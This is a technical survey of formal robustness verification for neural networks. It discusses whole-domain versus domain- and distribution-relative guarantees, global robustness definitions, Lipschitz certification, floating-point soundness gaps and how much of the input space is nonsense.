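# Whether robustness guarantees over the whole input domain are meaningful for image and language models

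## Input domains and three meanings of "all inputs"

Researchers in neural network verification prove mathematical statements about how a trained network behaves. Most of the work concerns robustness, which means that a small change to an input, such as a few altered pixels in a photograph, should not change the network's answer. Researchers usually prove this for one photograph at a time. Some have tried to prove statements about every input the network can accept, which are called whole-domain guarantees. Almost all of those inputs are noise or gibberish, so researchers disagree about whether such guarantees are relevant to safety.

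### A network as a function

A neural network takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes it as a graph in which each node performs a simple operation, such as taking a weighted sum or replacing a negative value with zero. The whole graph then computes a single function. The standard small example, and the running example from here on, is a classifier of handwritten digits. Its images come from MNIST, a public collection of scanned digits, and each one is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels. A pixel is a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so an image is a list of 784 numbers. The classifier $D$ returns ten scores, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score:

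$$D : [0,1]^{784} \to \mathbb{R}^{10}, \qquad \mathrm{class}(x) = \arg\max_i D(x)_i$$

The winning score minus the runner-up's is the confidence margin. Colour pictures need three numbers per pixel and otherwise work the same way.

The set to the left of the arrow is the input domain, meaning all the inputs the network can accept. It includes arrays of pixels that look nothing like a digit, such as television static. $D$ still assigns static a digit, because none of the ten outputs stands for "not a digit". Static is a nonsense input, a member of the domain that no person would recognise as an image, text or reading of the intended kind. If each pixel has 256 possible levels, as in the stored MNIST files, the domain has $256^{784}$ members, or about $10^{1888}$.

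A language model's input is text, which a program first cuts into tokens. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) describes tokens as the units that a model reads and writes; a token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The vocabulary is the fixed list of possible tokens. GPT-2's has about 50,000 entries, Llama 3's 128,000 and Gemma 3's 262,000. Given a sequence of tokens $t_1 \ldots t_n$, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, writes this distribution as $P_M(\cdot \mid t_1 \ldots t_n)$. To produce a reply, the software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end.

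Because of the random draws, the same prompt can produce different replies. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) therefore defines a language model as a function from prompts to probability distributions over whole replies. The function is total, meaning every finite string of tokens, even a senseless one, has an output. A vocabulary of 50,000 gives about $10^{470}$ strings of exactly 100 tokens.

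### Local robustness, and what testing leaves out

Local robustness is a property of a network at one given input. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual definition, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) still uses essentially the same one. For the digit classifier, an image $x_0$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, it reads:

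$$\forall x' \in [0,1]^{784}: \quad \|x' - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(x') = \mathrm{class}(x_0)$$

The symbol $\forall$ means "for every", and the double bars with the subscript $\infty$ stand for the largest change to any single pixel. If the image is a handwritten 7 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, each pixel may independently rise or fall by up to a tenth of the full range, and the classifier must give the same answer as for the original image.

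The formula requires the answer to be constant but not necessarily correct, so a network that reads the 7 as a 1 throughout the neighbourhood is locally robust there. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, avoid this by including the true digit in the condition. Text needs a different definition of a small change. In Albarghouthi's example, someone replaces "delightful" with "enjoyable" in a film review, and a classifier that judged the original review positive should also judge the edited one positive.

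The usual and much simpler way to evaluate $D$ is to run it on the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set and count the right answers. Fijalkow and Gupta took eight classifiers that all scored above 99% on that set and tested them on images from a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. They had trained this model on rotated, sheared and shifted digits as well as ordinary ones. Scores fell to between 92.8% and 97.7%. Some of that drop may come from bad pictures, since five people could identify only 96 of 100 generated digits. But the classifiers, which had scored nearly the same on the test set, differed by up to five percentage points on the generated images.

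A researcher could instead check local robustness at every test image, so that each check covers a small box of images around one point. But as Katz and colleagues note, robustness at the checked points need not carry over to others. Checking enough points to cover the whole domain is impossible, however fast the verifier. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each box is 0.2 wide, so five of them span one pixel's range, and covering the domain takes $5^{784}$ boxes, about $10^{548}$. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, add that even a finite list of relevant neighbourhoods can be too long to get through, because each check takes time. In 2017 Katz and colleagues checked five points on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 hidden neurons. A check on one machine took from 5 seconds to more than ten hours, depending on the point and on how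 much change in the scores they tolerated. Verifiers have become much faster since then.

### What a proof establishes

A test runs the network on one input, while a proof shows that no input meeting a stated condition produces a forbidden output. Albarghouthi writes such statements as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. A counterexample is any input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition.

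The verifier of Katz and colleagues searches for counterexamples. It writes the network's arithmetic as a system of constraints, adds the precondition and the negation of the postcondition, and looks for numbers that satisfy them all. Any solution is a counterexample. If the verifier establishes that no solution exists, the property holds for every input that meets the precondition, including inputs that nobody will ever run. Such a proof rules out failure on every image it covers, which ten thousand passed tests cannot do for an untested image.

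*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a verifier as a procedure that returns "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A guarantee needs soundness but not completeness, because a sound, incomplete verifier only leaves some true properties unproved.

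Even a sound proof applies only to a mathematical object under stated assumptions, one of which is the exact set of trained weights. Retraining the same design from another random starting point produces a different network, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* documents how widely provable robustness can vary between such networks.

Verifiers also assume exact real-number arithmetic, while computers round. In single precision, a common number format, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0, and in double precision as 1. Szász and colleagues used such differences to deliberately build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave on particular hardware or software. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tried. Even without an attacker, numerical discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs, according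 to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification offers a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", but that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, behave.

### Three ways to say "all inputs"

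Let $X$ be the input domain $[0,1]^{784}$, and let $R_\varepsilon(x)$ mean "$D$ is locally robust at $x$ with radius $\varepsilon$". A researcher who wants to guarantee robustness beyond a list of checked points has to decide which $x$ the guarantee should cover.

The most literal choice is every member of the domain:

$$\forall x \in X: \; R_\varepsilon(x)$$

This is a whole-domain guarantee. No useful classifier can satisfy it as stated, because some images always lie next to the boundary between two classes. Workable definitions of global robustness exempt those images, for example by covering only images classified with a minimum confidence margin.

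One can also describe a smaller set $S$ inside $X$ and prove the property for every member of that:

$$\forall x \in S: \; R_\varepsilon(x), \qquad S \subset X$$

This is a domain-relative guarantee. $S$ might contain every image within 0.1 of some test image, or every image produced by a generator whose settings are meaningful to people. *Generate and Verify* (2020) takes the second approach, and its proofs cover infinite sets of generated images. The difficulty is describing $S$. Fijalkow and Gupta ultimately want a classifier that is right about every real-life image of every category, under every perturbation. The first question they raise about this goal is how anyone could quantify over all real-life images.

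The last option is to give up on "every" and let a small share of inputs fail. Let $P$ be a probability distribution over images and $\delta$ the tolerated probability of failure:

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\big[R_\varepsilon(x)\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

This is a distribution-relative guarantee. With $\delta = 0.001$, on average at most one in a thousand images drawn from $P$ may violate the property. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) proposed a guarantee of this type in *Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their formula limits how far the outputs for two nearby inputs may differ.

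The whole-domain statement implies the other two, for any $S$ and any $P$. The domain-relative statement implies a distribution-relative one, with $\delta$ equal to the probability that a draw from $P$ falls outside $S$. None of these implications holds in reverse. Suppose $D$ changes its answer whenever the top-left pixel rises above 0.9, and that pixel is black in every ordinary scan. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the flaw breaks local robustness only at images whose top-left pixel is 0.8 or brighter. If $S$ consists of images close to ordinary scans, it contains no such images, and if $P$ resembles ordinary scanning, it almost never produces them. Both weaker guarantees can therefore hold even though anyone who knows about the flaw can change the answer at will by brightening that pixel. An attempt to prove the whole-domain statement would fail and could expose the flaw, although the counterexample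 might well be an image of random noise with a bright top-left pixel.

Researchers use the word "global" for more than one of these statements. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports that the field has no agreed definition of global robustness. Katz and colleagues apply the term to any chosen region, up to the entire input space. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input number. Fijalkow and Gupta apply the term to a probability under a generative model.

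### The dispute

In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines it. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A growing body of work now recommends it for frontier AI.

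A threat model describes who or what chooses the inputs, and with what knowledge and means. Rain on a camera lens can alter an image by chance, or an attacker can alter it deliberately. The attacker may be able to inspect the network's weights (white-box access) or only submit inputs and observe outputs (black-box access).

Critics object that whole-domain guarantees cover inputs that matter little. Albarghouthi, discussing a requirement that two networks agree on every possible input, argues that most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise and that nobody cares how a network classifies them. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) makes the related point that counterexamples may not be meaningful when the inputs under study do not correspond to meaningful regions. Mangal and colleagues consider robustness over the whole domain too strong to be practical, and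 argue that a failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable where no adversary picks the inputs. Defenders answer that nobody has a formal description of the meaningful inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore treat the whole domain as an over-approximation, a larger set that is sure to contain the meaningful images. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), global robustness captures what a system needs in order to certify each input as it arrives, without a list of inputs drawn up beforehand. Fukuda and colleagues add that control systems, such as a car's adaptive cruise control, often need consistent behaviour over a wide region of inputs. Neither side disputes that a whole-domain proof covers the meaningful inputs. They disagree about whether that coverage justifies constraining how a network treats noise, and about whether anyone can describe the meaningful inputs well enough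 to prove something about those alone.

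## Definitions of global robustness that a network can satisfy

Only a classifier that gives every input the same answer can satisfy the original definition of robustness over the whole domain. Researchers have revised the definition in several ways, each of which gives up something different, and some of the revised definitions can hold for a network without constraining it at all.

### Why the plain definition fails

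An image that the digit classifier $D$ classifies as a 3 can be turned into one it classifies as an 8 in ten equal steps, with every pixel moving in a straight line from its old value to its new one. No pixel changes by more than 0.1 per step. Since the first and last images get different classes, the class must change during at least one step. The images before and after that step differ by at most 0.1 per pixel but get different classes, which breaks the guarantee for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The same argument works for a smaller $\varepsilon$ with more steps, and it only requires that $D$ outputs at least two different classes.

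Inputs next to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, always violate the plain definition. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen start from this problem, as do Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. Restricting the domain to realistic images would not remove the problem if those images form a continuous family, as the outputs of a generative model usually do. The step-by-step argument fails only where a gap wider than $\varepsilon$ separates the classes. Athavale and colleagues point out that some fairness verifiers had relied on such gaps. These verifiers split the inputs by a categorical attribute and allowed the answer to change only between the parts, which does not work for pixels.

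A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows what each repair does. Its input is a single pixel $x$ between 0 and 1. It has two classes, "bright" with score $2x$ and "dark" with score $2 - 2x$, and the difference between the scores is

$$m(x) = 4x - 2$$

The answer is "bright" when $m(x)$ is positive and "dark" when it is negative, so the boundary lies at $x = 0.5$. The confidence margin is $|m(x)|$, which rises from 0 at the boundary to 2 at either end of the range. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the plain definition fails at every $x$ strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. For example, the pixel value 0.52 is "bright", but 0.42 is "dark".

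### Limiting how far the scores move

One way out is to ignore the class and constrain the scores. Katz and colleagues took this route in 2017. Fukuda and colleagues state the property for a box $\Omega$ of inputs and one output $i$ of the network:

$$\forall x, x' \in \Omega: \quad \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |D(x)_i - D(x')_i| \le \eta$$

In the one-pixel classifier, changing the pixel by 0.1 changes each score by exactly 0.2, so the property holds over the whole domain with $\eta = 0.2$. This includes the decision boundary, because the scores change smoothly there even though the predicted class switches abruptly.

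Engineers want this property for a network whose output is a number, such as the acceleration command of a cruise control. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that it is the wrong property for a classifier, because a tiny change in the scores can still change which class scores highest. But if no score changes by more than $\eta$, the margin between two scores changes by at most $2\eta$, so any input with a margin above $2\eta$ keeps its class. In the example, that limit is 0.4.

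Properties like this one are harder to prove than local robustness because both inputs vary, whereas local robustness fixes one of them. A verifier therefore has to analyze two runs of the network at once. The usual method is to make two copies of the network, link their inputs, and search for the largest difference between their outputs. Fukuda and colleagues track the difference between each neuron and its counterpart in the other copy. When their bounds are too loose, they split the problem by the sign of one of those differences.

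They tried their tool, SABRE, on 817 such problems with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons. Together with the simpler method it builds on, SABRE settled 319 of them within time limits of seven minutes to two hours. But for the networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small colour photographs), $\Omega$ was a box around a single image that reached at most 12/256, or about 0.05, per pixel, which is smaller than the box covered by a local robustness check with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

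### A confidence threshold

A second repair keeps the class but exempts inputs near the boundary, which it recognises by their low confidence. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen require robustness only where the margin reaches a threshold $\delta$, which here is a margin and not a probability. For changes of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel, their definition amounts to:

$$\forall x, x' \in X: \quad \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\wedge\; \mathrm{margin}(x) \ge \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(x') = \mathrm{class}(x)$$

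A higher $\delta$ exempts more inputs, so the property becomes easier to satisfy and covers less. The smallest $\delta$ for which it holds is therefore the informative one. In the one-pixel classifier, a change of 0.1 moves $m(x)$ by 0.4, which can change the class of an input with a margin of 0.3 but not one with a margin of 0.5. The minimal $\delta$ is 0.4, although an input with a margin of exactly 0.4 can end in a tie. The guarantee then covers every pixel value below 0.4 or above 0.6, which is 80% of the domain.

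Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the largest-margin input whose class a permitted change can alter. The margin of each such input it finds is a lower bound on the minimal $\delta$. An optimisation solver gives an upper bound by proving that no such input exists above a certain margin. It remains unknown whether such inputs exist between the two bounds, but this range shrinks the longer the solver runs. VHAGaR also handles changes in brightness, shifts, rotations and similar alterations, and it can allow some mistakes but not others. For example, a designer might accept a perturbed dog being classified as a cat but not as a truck.

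In 2024, given three hours per problem, VHAGaR left an average gap of 1.9 between its two bounds, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, a general-purpose verifier. In one problem, a black square of three by three pixels covered the middle of images given to a small MNIST network. The task was to find how confident the network must be in a 2 before the square can no longer change its answer to 3. VHAGaR found the exact value, while Marabou's bounds stayed 86.6 apart. Random sampling, which can find failures but can't rule them out, gave a third of the exact value, so anyone using that figure as the threshold would have trusted answers that the square could change.

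Athavale and colleagues proposed the same kind of exemption in 2024 but measured confidence differently. They use the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and take the probability of the winning class. With two classes this is just another scale for the margin:

$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mathrm{margin}(x)}}$$

In the example, the threshold of 0.4 corresponds to a confidence of 60%, and the largest margin the classifier can reach, 2, corresponds to 88%. With more than two classes, this conversion is no longer exact, because the probability also depends on the scores of the classes ranked third and below.

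### Confidence on both sides

Many systems do not act on an uncertain answer. They pass it to a person or defer the decision. For such a system the threshold definition is stricter than necessary, according to Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. Suppose a classifier is 95% sure that a photograph shows a dog, and a few altered pixels make it 60% sure of a cat. The threshold definition counts this as a violation. If the system rejects every answer below 80%, nobody will ever act on "cat". Their symmetric definition therefore requires agreement only when both answers are confident:

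$$\forall x, x' \in X: \quad \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\wedge\; \mathrm{conf}(x) > \tau \;\wedge\; \mathrm{conf}(x') > \tau \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(x') = \mathrm{class}(x)$$

In the one-pixel classifier, two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary that both have margins above 0.2 differ in $m$ by more than 0.4, which is more than a pixel change of 0.1 can produce. The smallest threshold is therefore a margin of 0.2, or 55% confidence, which is half the margin the one-sided definition needs. However, an attacker may still turn confident answers into rejected ones. For example, the system accepts a pixel value of 0.56, which has a margin of 0.24, but lowering it to 0.46 produces "dark" with a margin of 0.16, which the system rejects. Whether that is harmless depends on what happens to rejected inputs, since a border gate can send a traveller to an officer but a car at full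 speed has fewer options.

Athavale and colleagues built a tool, TwoSafe, that tries to prove either version. It represents a set of inputs as a zonotope, the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several directions. The tool passes one zonotope for each input of the pair through the network, along with a third that bounds the difference between them. Subtracting the two output ranges would be simpler, but it would ignore how close together the inputs started. In a two-neuron illustration with two identical inputs, subtraction gives a range of −1 to 1 for the difference, although the true difference is zero. At the output, TwoSafe checks whether the network could confidently assign the two inputs of any pair in the set to different classes. If the check is inconclusive, the tool splits the set in two and tries again.

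The table gives the lowest confidence thresholds for which TwoSafe completed a proof within two hours. The lowest threshold tested was 60%. ReLU units are nodes that replace negative values with zero.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | Change $\varepsilon$ | One-sided | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam prediction | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 60% | 60% |
| Particle classification at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 90% | 80% |
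| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 70% | 60% |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60% | 60% |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

The activity-recognition network uses wearable sensors to infer whether someone is walking, standing and so on. Of the results in the table, its proof comes closest to a whole-domain guarantee for a network in practical use, because it covers the full normalised range of all 561 inputs. However, the proof only allows each input to change by up to 1/200 of its range. For changes of that size, the symmetric property is false at a 60% confidence threshold, because TwoSafe found two neighbouring inputs to which the network gives confident but different answers. The collision-avoidance proof covers only a restricted box of flight situations.

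The 2024 method that TwoSafe improves on handled networks of up to 15 ReLU units, so 500 is a large step, but only compared with that method. VHAGaR, which works with margins, had already handled image classifiers with 784 or more inputs.

### Guarantees that cover no input

The guarantee is vacuous for the one-pixel classifier when $\delta$ is 3, because no input has a margin above 2 and so none meets the condition. The same happens at a softmax threshold of 90%, since the classifier's confidence never exceeds 88%. Such a guarantee would also hold for any other classifier whose margins stay below the threshold, including one that is wrong about every pixel.

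Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their results. TwoSafe runs the centres of its zonotopes through the network and records whether any of them clears the confidence threshold, but it does not otherwise search for a confident input. At least one centre cleared the threshold for every network except collision avoidance. The collision-avoidance proofs may therefore be vacuous, with no input confident enough for the guarantee to apply, even though the hardest proof took two hours to compute. The timings also suggest this. The one-sided proof for that network took 6,742 seconds at a threshold of 70% and 182 seconds at 99%, which Athavale and colleagues attribute to less of the domain remaining to be proved at the higher threshold.

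One confident input is also weak evidence that a guarantee is useful, because that input may be the centre of a zonotope, which need not resemble anything a sensor has recorded. Guarantees range continuously from vacuous to useful. With $\delta = 1.9$, the guarantee for the one-pixel classifier covers only the darkest and brightest 2.5% of pixel values.

Readers also cannot judge a threshold without knowing what margins the network produces. Doubling both scores leaves every answer unchanged, but it doubles every margin and raises the minimal $\delta$ from 0.4 to 0.8. A published value of $\delta$ should therefore come with the share of ordinary inputs whose margins exceed it. For a digit classifier, one could compute this share from the test images in seconds.

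### A Lipschitz bound and the option to abstain

The definitions so far fix a threshold and ask a verifier to search the domain for violations. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), replaces the search with a bound on how steep the network can be. A Lipschitz constant $K$ for the margin function is a number that satisfies

$$\forall x, x' \in X: \quad |m(x) - m(x')| \le K \, \|x - x'\|$$

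Once $K$ is known, each input comes with its own guarantee. The margin has to fall to zero before the answer can change, and it falls by at most $K$ per unit of distance, so the answer is stable within the radius

$$r(x) = \frac{\mathrm{margin}(x)}{K}$$

The one-pixel classifier has $K = 4$. A white pixel, $x = 1$, has a margin of 2 and a certified radius of 0.5, which is exactly its distance from the boundary. With more than two classes, each class other than the predicted one has its own constant and radius, and the certified radius is the smallest of these radii.

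To turn this into a classifier that is robust everywhere, Leino and colleagues add an extra answer, "abstain". Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, describe its score as the runner-up's score plus a fixed amount. Written with the constant $K$ of the margin, and with $y$ for the winning class, it is

$$D(x)_\bot = \max_{j \ne y} D(x)_j + K\varepsilon$$

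The classifier abstains when this score is the highest, which happens when the margin is below $K\varepsilon$. In the example, $K\varepsilon$ is 0.4. At $x = 0.7$, the scores are 1.4 for "bright", 0.6 for "dark" and 1.0 for "abstain", so the classifier answers "bright". At $x = 0.55$, they are 1.1, 0.9 and 1.3, so it abstains, as it does for every pixel value between 0.4 and 0.6.

A change of 0.1 can still move an input from "bright" to "abstain", but never from "bright" to "dark". The guarantee holds over the whole domain, and the system applies it to each new input by comparing the input's margin with $K\varepsilon$. This check establishes more than the symmetric definition requires, because every input that gets an answer would keep its class under any change of 0.1 even if the classifier could not abstain. A designer who only wanted to rule out contradictory answers could have the classifier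 abstain below a margin of 0.2.

The weakness of a Lipschitz guarantee is that $K$ has to hold for the steepest place in the domain, so one steep region among images of static shrinks the certified radius of every handwritten digit. The usual way to calculate $K$ is to multiply the constants of the network's layers, which gives a valid constant for the whole network but one that can be too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. Over many layers such errors multiply until the certified radii are close to zero and the classifier abstains on nearly everything, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

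Researchers therefore train networks for which the product is accurate. If every layer's weights form an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without stretching it, each constant is 1 and so is the product. Training must also increase the margins, because small margins give small radii even when $K$ is exact. Brau and colleagues illustrate both points with one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on it, yet its prediction changed at a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

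### Certified accuracy and the size of the networks

The standard measure for these networks is certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. The measure requires correctness because a certified prediction can still be wrong.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, measured 95.4% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, 79.5% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) at 0.25, and 36% on CIFAR-10 at 0.141. They used a simple design in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. For more advanced designs, they cite a 2024 result of 78.1% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius of 0.141. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, have since improved on earlier Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 and several harder datasets, with a gain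 of up to 8% at a radius of 1 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Unlike the $\varepsilon$ of the previous definitions, these radii are Euclidean distances, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A radius of 0.141 allows one colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture to change by 36 of its 255 steps. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, it allows less than one step each, which no one could see. On MNIST, changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 covers a Euclidean distance of 2.8, more than nine times the radius at which Tobler and colleagues certified their network. A network can therefore have high certified accuracy while being protected only against very small changes.

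The Lipschitz approach works on much larger networks than TwoSafe does. The networks of Hu and colleagues have one to two billion parameters, and certified accuracy was still rising with size. TwoSafe's largest network, with 561 inputs and 500 units, has at most about 284,000 weights. The 2020 language model GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 600,000 times as many as TwoSafe's largest network, and later models have passed a trillion. A verifier that searches for violations has more cases to consider with every added neuron, whereas a Lipschitz certificate takes one run of the network.

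Besides size, attention is another obstacle to certifying frontier models. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which use attention to decide how strongly each token should influence the others. Attention multiplies the input by itself, and its steepness grows with the size of the input, much as the slope of $x^2$ grows with $x$. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention therefore has no Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded. Modified versions do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of image networks without attention. LipNeXt avoids attention and mixes information across the image by shifting parts of it horizontally and vertically.

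### Why a proof can fail in running code

A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it has flaws. Tobler and colleagues examined the code that Leino and colleagues had published for their certifier and found three ways to make it certify answers that were not robust.

To estimate the Lipschitz constant, the certifier's code calculates how far a layer can stretch its input by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the layer's weights. After each round, it divides the vector by its length plus a tiny number that prevents division by zero. When the weights are very small, that number is large enough to matter, and the estimate comes out too low. An attacker can cause this without changing what the network computes, by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next. Tobler and colleagues did so with an MNIST network that had not been trained for robustness.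 The certifier calculated a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. The researchers then found successful attacks within that radius on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which had been certified as robust.

A second mistake is that the code certifies the answer at any radius when all scores are equal. In the one-pixel classifier this happens at $x = 0.5$, so the most fragile input in the domain would receive the strongest possible certificate. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs, and Tobler and colleagues found them for all three of their image networks. The third problem is that rounding can turn the constant of a network with extremely small weights into zero.

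Even without these bugs, the estimation method is unsafe because it approaches the true constant from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier that approaches the constant from above and calculates with exact fractions. They proved the program correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. On their MNIST network, it certified only 0.02 percentage points fewer test images than the unverified code. Calculating the constants took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. Checking each answer then took about 8 milliseconds.

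Tobler and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap in their proof, which treats the network itself as if it calculated with real numbers, although in use it rounds. Szász and colleagues deliberately built networks that exploit this gap. The outputs of some depend on the order in which a computer adds long lists of numbers, which affects the rounding and varies with the hardware and software. On one graphics processor, one such MNIST network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when it processed them ten at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time, with the same weights and images.

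The verifiers that gave wrong results for these networks check local robustness, but a whole-domain proof about the same idealised function would also ignore rounding in the deployed network. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not remove that rounding. Szász and colleagues prove that a standard method of tracking rounding errors gives valid bounds if the deployed system always adds its numbers in one known order and precision, but large networks rarely run that way. LipNeXt, for instance, uses low-precision arithmetic in training to save time, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process.

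## Whether properties of nonsense inputs have any meaning

Even a sound proof about the code that actually runs would be of little use if the inputs it covered did not matter. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, object that nobody normally expects a network to process data unlike its training data. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, add that developers may have no wish to verify a property for noise. Together with Albarghouthi's remark that most combinations of pixels are meaningless, these objections amount to an argument with four premises:

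1. Almost all of the input domain is nonsense.
2. A nonsense input has no correct output.
3. Nonsense inputs do not occur in use.
4. Safety concerns only what occurs in use.

The conclusion is that properties of the whole domain are irrelevant to safety.

Few people would dispute that safety concerns what happens in use, as long as "use" includes misuse. Whether deployed systems receive nonsense inputs, including from attackers, is a factual question that the next section covers. The claims about how much nonsense there is, and that it has no correct output, can be tested without looking at any deployed system.

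### How much of the domain is nonsense

If every pixel of a scanned 7 changes by up to a tenth of its range, the result still looks like a 7. Each pixel can then take at most 51 of its 256 levels, so the scan has at most $51^{784}$ such neighbours, or about $10^{1339}$. The whole domain has $10^{1888}$ images, so these neighbours make up at most one part in $10^{549}$ of it. The neighbourhoods of $10^{20}$ handwritten digits, far more than people have ever written, would together fill at most one part in $10^{529}$. People can read digits through much heavier noise than this, and counting those images could raise the share by hundreds of orders of magnitude, but it would still be far too small for anyone to find a digit by setting pixels at random.

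For text, the predictability of language gives an estimate. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran the language model Llama 3.3 over 925 stories from Reddit and recorded the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The average surprise was 2.56 nats per token, a nat being the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit. A writer who chose among 13 equally likely tokens at every step would be about as hard to predict, since $e^{2.56} \approx 13$. The number of typical passages of 100 tokens, compared with the number of sequences that Llama 3's vocabulary allows, is then roughly

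$$e^{2.56 \times 100} \approx 10^{111} \quad \text{out of} \quad 128{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{511}$$

On this estimate, one sequence in $10^{400}$ is a passage that someone might plausibly write. Readers can also understand many passages that nobody is likely to write, so the readable share is larger. But even if 1,000 tokens were acceptable at every step, there would be $10^{300}$ readable sequences, or one in $10^{211}$.

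A calculation from characters instead of tokens gives a similar result. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used a model with 100,278 possible tokens, which averaged 4.79 characters each on web text. Claude Shannon estimated that each character of English carries about one bit. At that rate 100 tokens carry 479 bits, which gives $10^{144}$ plausible passages among $10^{500}$ possible sequences, or one in $10^{356}$. Scheibner and colleagues also found that web text keeps getting more predictable as the preceding context grows, out to about 10,000 characters, so the share of plausible text shrinks even faster for long inputs than these figures suggest.

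Almost all of the domain is therefore nonsense by any reasonable count, but that proportion does not determine whether a statement about every input is true. A statement about every pixel array is false whether it fails at one array or at half of them. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) addresses this limitation by proposing to count violations instead of stopping at the first one. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, its method proved that at least 2.35% of the inputs in a region violate a safety property, or 23,547 points when inputs are rounded to three decimals. An ordinary verifier would have returned "false" and a single counterexample, just as it would if only one point violated the property.

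The number of nonsense inputs matters for a guarantee that allows a small share of failures. If that share is measured over all pixel arrays equally, a network could satisfy the property on 99.9999% of them and violate it on every digit anyone has ever written. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* argues against the uniform distribution over the input space because it does not correspond to the meaningful regions. A whole-domain guarantee allows no failures beyond its stated exceptions, so outside those exceptions it must hold on the digits too, however few they are.

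The sceptic could use the numbers to argue that a whole-domain guarantee involves a trade-off. A network that has to behave well on static may do worse on digits as a result, and steepness elsewhere in the domain already weakens Lipschitz certificates for digits. The guarantee may therefore not be worth having for a particular network, but it is still meaningful.

### Properties that need no right answer

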